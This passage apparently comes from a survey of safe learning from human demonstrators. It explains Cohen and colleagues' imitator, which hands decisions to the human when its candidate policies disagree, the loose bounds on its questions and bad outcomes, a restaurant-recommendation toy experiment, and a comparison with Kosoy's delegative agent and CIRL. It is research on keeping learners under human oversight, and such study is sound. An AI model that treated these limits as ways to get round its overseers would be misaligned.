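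For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any remaining policy assigns to it. Suppose two policies remain. One gives tea 60%, coffee 30% and juice 10%, and the other gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. The lowest values are 50%, 30% and 5%, which add up to 85%. The imitator chooses a drink with these probabilities, and with the remaining 15% probability it asks the demonstrator to choose. If any remaining policy gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own. Kosoy's agent applies a similar test before it acts.

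As long as the imitator keeps the demonstrator's true policy among its candidates, it never chooses an action on its own more often than she would. If it asks her to act with probability q, she may also choose that action, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + q) times what it would be if she always acted. Over ten steps with q = 0.1, a disastrous sequence of actions is at most 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as likely as it would be if she took every step.

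Let w be the prior weight of the true policy and |A| the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove three results that together limit the danger:

- The true policy stays among those the imitator keeps, at every step, with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- If q_t is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of q_t³ over all steps is at most s = |A|α^(−3)(24/w + 12).
- Suppose a bad event would happen within t steps with probability p if the demonstrator always acted. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true policy stays among those it keeps, is at most t²s / [log(t²s/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

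The limit on questions means the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop. For example, if q_t = 1/√t, the sum of the cubes is finite, but the demonstrator would answer about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. The bound on bad events falls to zero as p does, but very slowly, roughly as 1/(log 1/p)³.

With realistic numbers, these bounds guarantee very little. If w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and there are ten actions, the true policy stays among those the imitator keeps with probability at least 99%. But s is about 2.4 × 10^16, so at one step per second, the limit on questions would allow the imitator to ask at every step for hundreds of millions of years. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on bad events falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−12,500,000), so it is useful mainly for things the demonstrator would never do. If the list of policies contains all fast programs,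 weighted by length as in the universal prior, w could be far smaller than 0.01 and the bounds far worse. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest raising w by first watching the demonstrator for a while.

The toy example went much better than the bounds guarantee. An imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it had 531,441 possible policies to choose between. About 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times on average, and no client left because of unsuitable recommendations.

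All three results assume that the true policy is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. The designer also has to estimate w to choose α. The bound on bad events also requires that the world and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. That condition fails if the travel agent becomes careless because she expects the machine to do most of the work.

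### What the person supplies

| Approach | What the person does | What the learner starts with | Can it do better than she does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Acts alongside the robot, ideally to teach it | The dynamics and a prior over goals | Yes, by using its own abilities to pursue her goal |
| Kosoy, visible reward | Takes over risky steps and avoids every trap | The reward and a finite list of MDPs | Yes, even if she rarely acts optimally |
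| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Takes over uncertain steps, with an optimal action always the most likely | A list of environments and goals | Only by avoiding her occasional mistakes |
| Cohen and colleagues | Takes over when the likely policies disagree | A list of policies that includes hers | No, it aims to act as she would |

Delegation makes it much easier to record what the person does. When she takes over, she chooses from the machine's own list of actions, so nobody has to identify her decisions in a video. But the machine learns about her only from the decisions it hands to her. If she has cooked for years without using its controls, it can't learn from that cooking unless it can also interpret video of it.

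The methods that protect a learner from unknown traps also limit what it can achieve. Suppose a new drug would cure a patient, but the patient's doctor hasn't heard of it and so never prescribes it. An imitator of the doctor wouldn't prescribe it either. Kosoy's agent would treat the drug as a possible trap, since its only evidence is that the doctor never chooses it. A CIRL robot could prescribe the drug, but only because its designers had already specified what the drug does.
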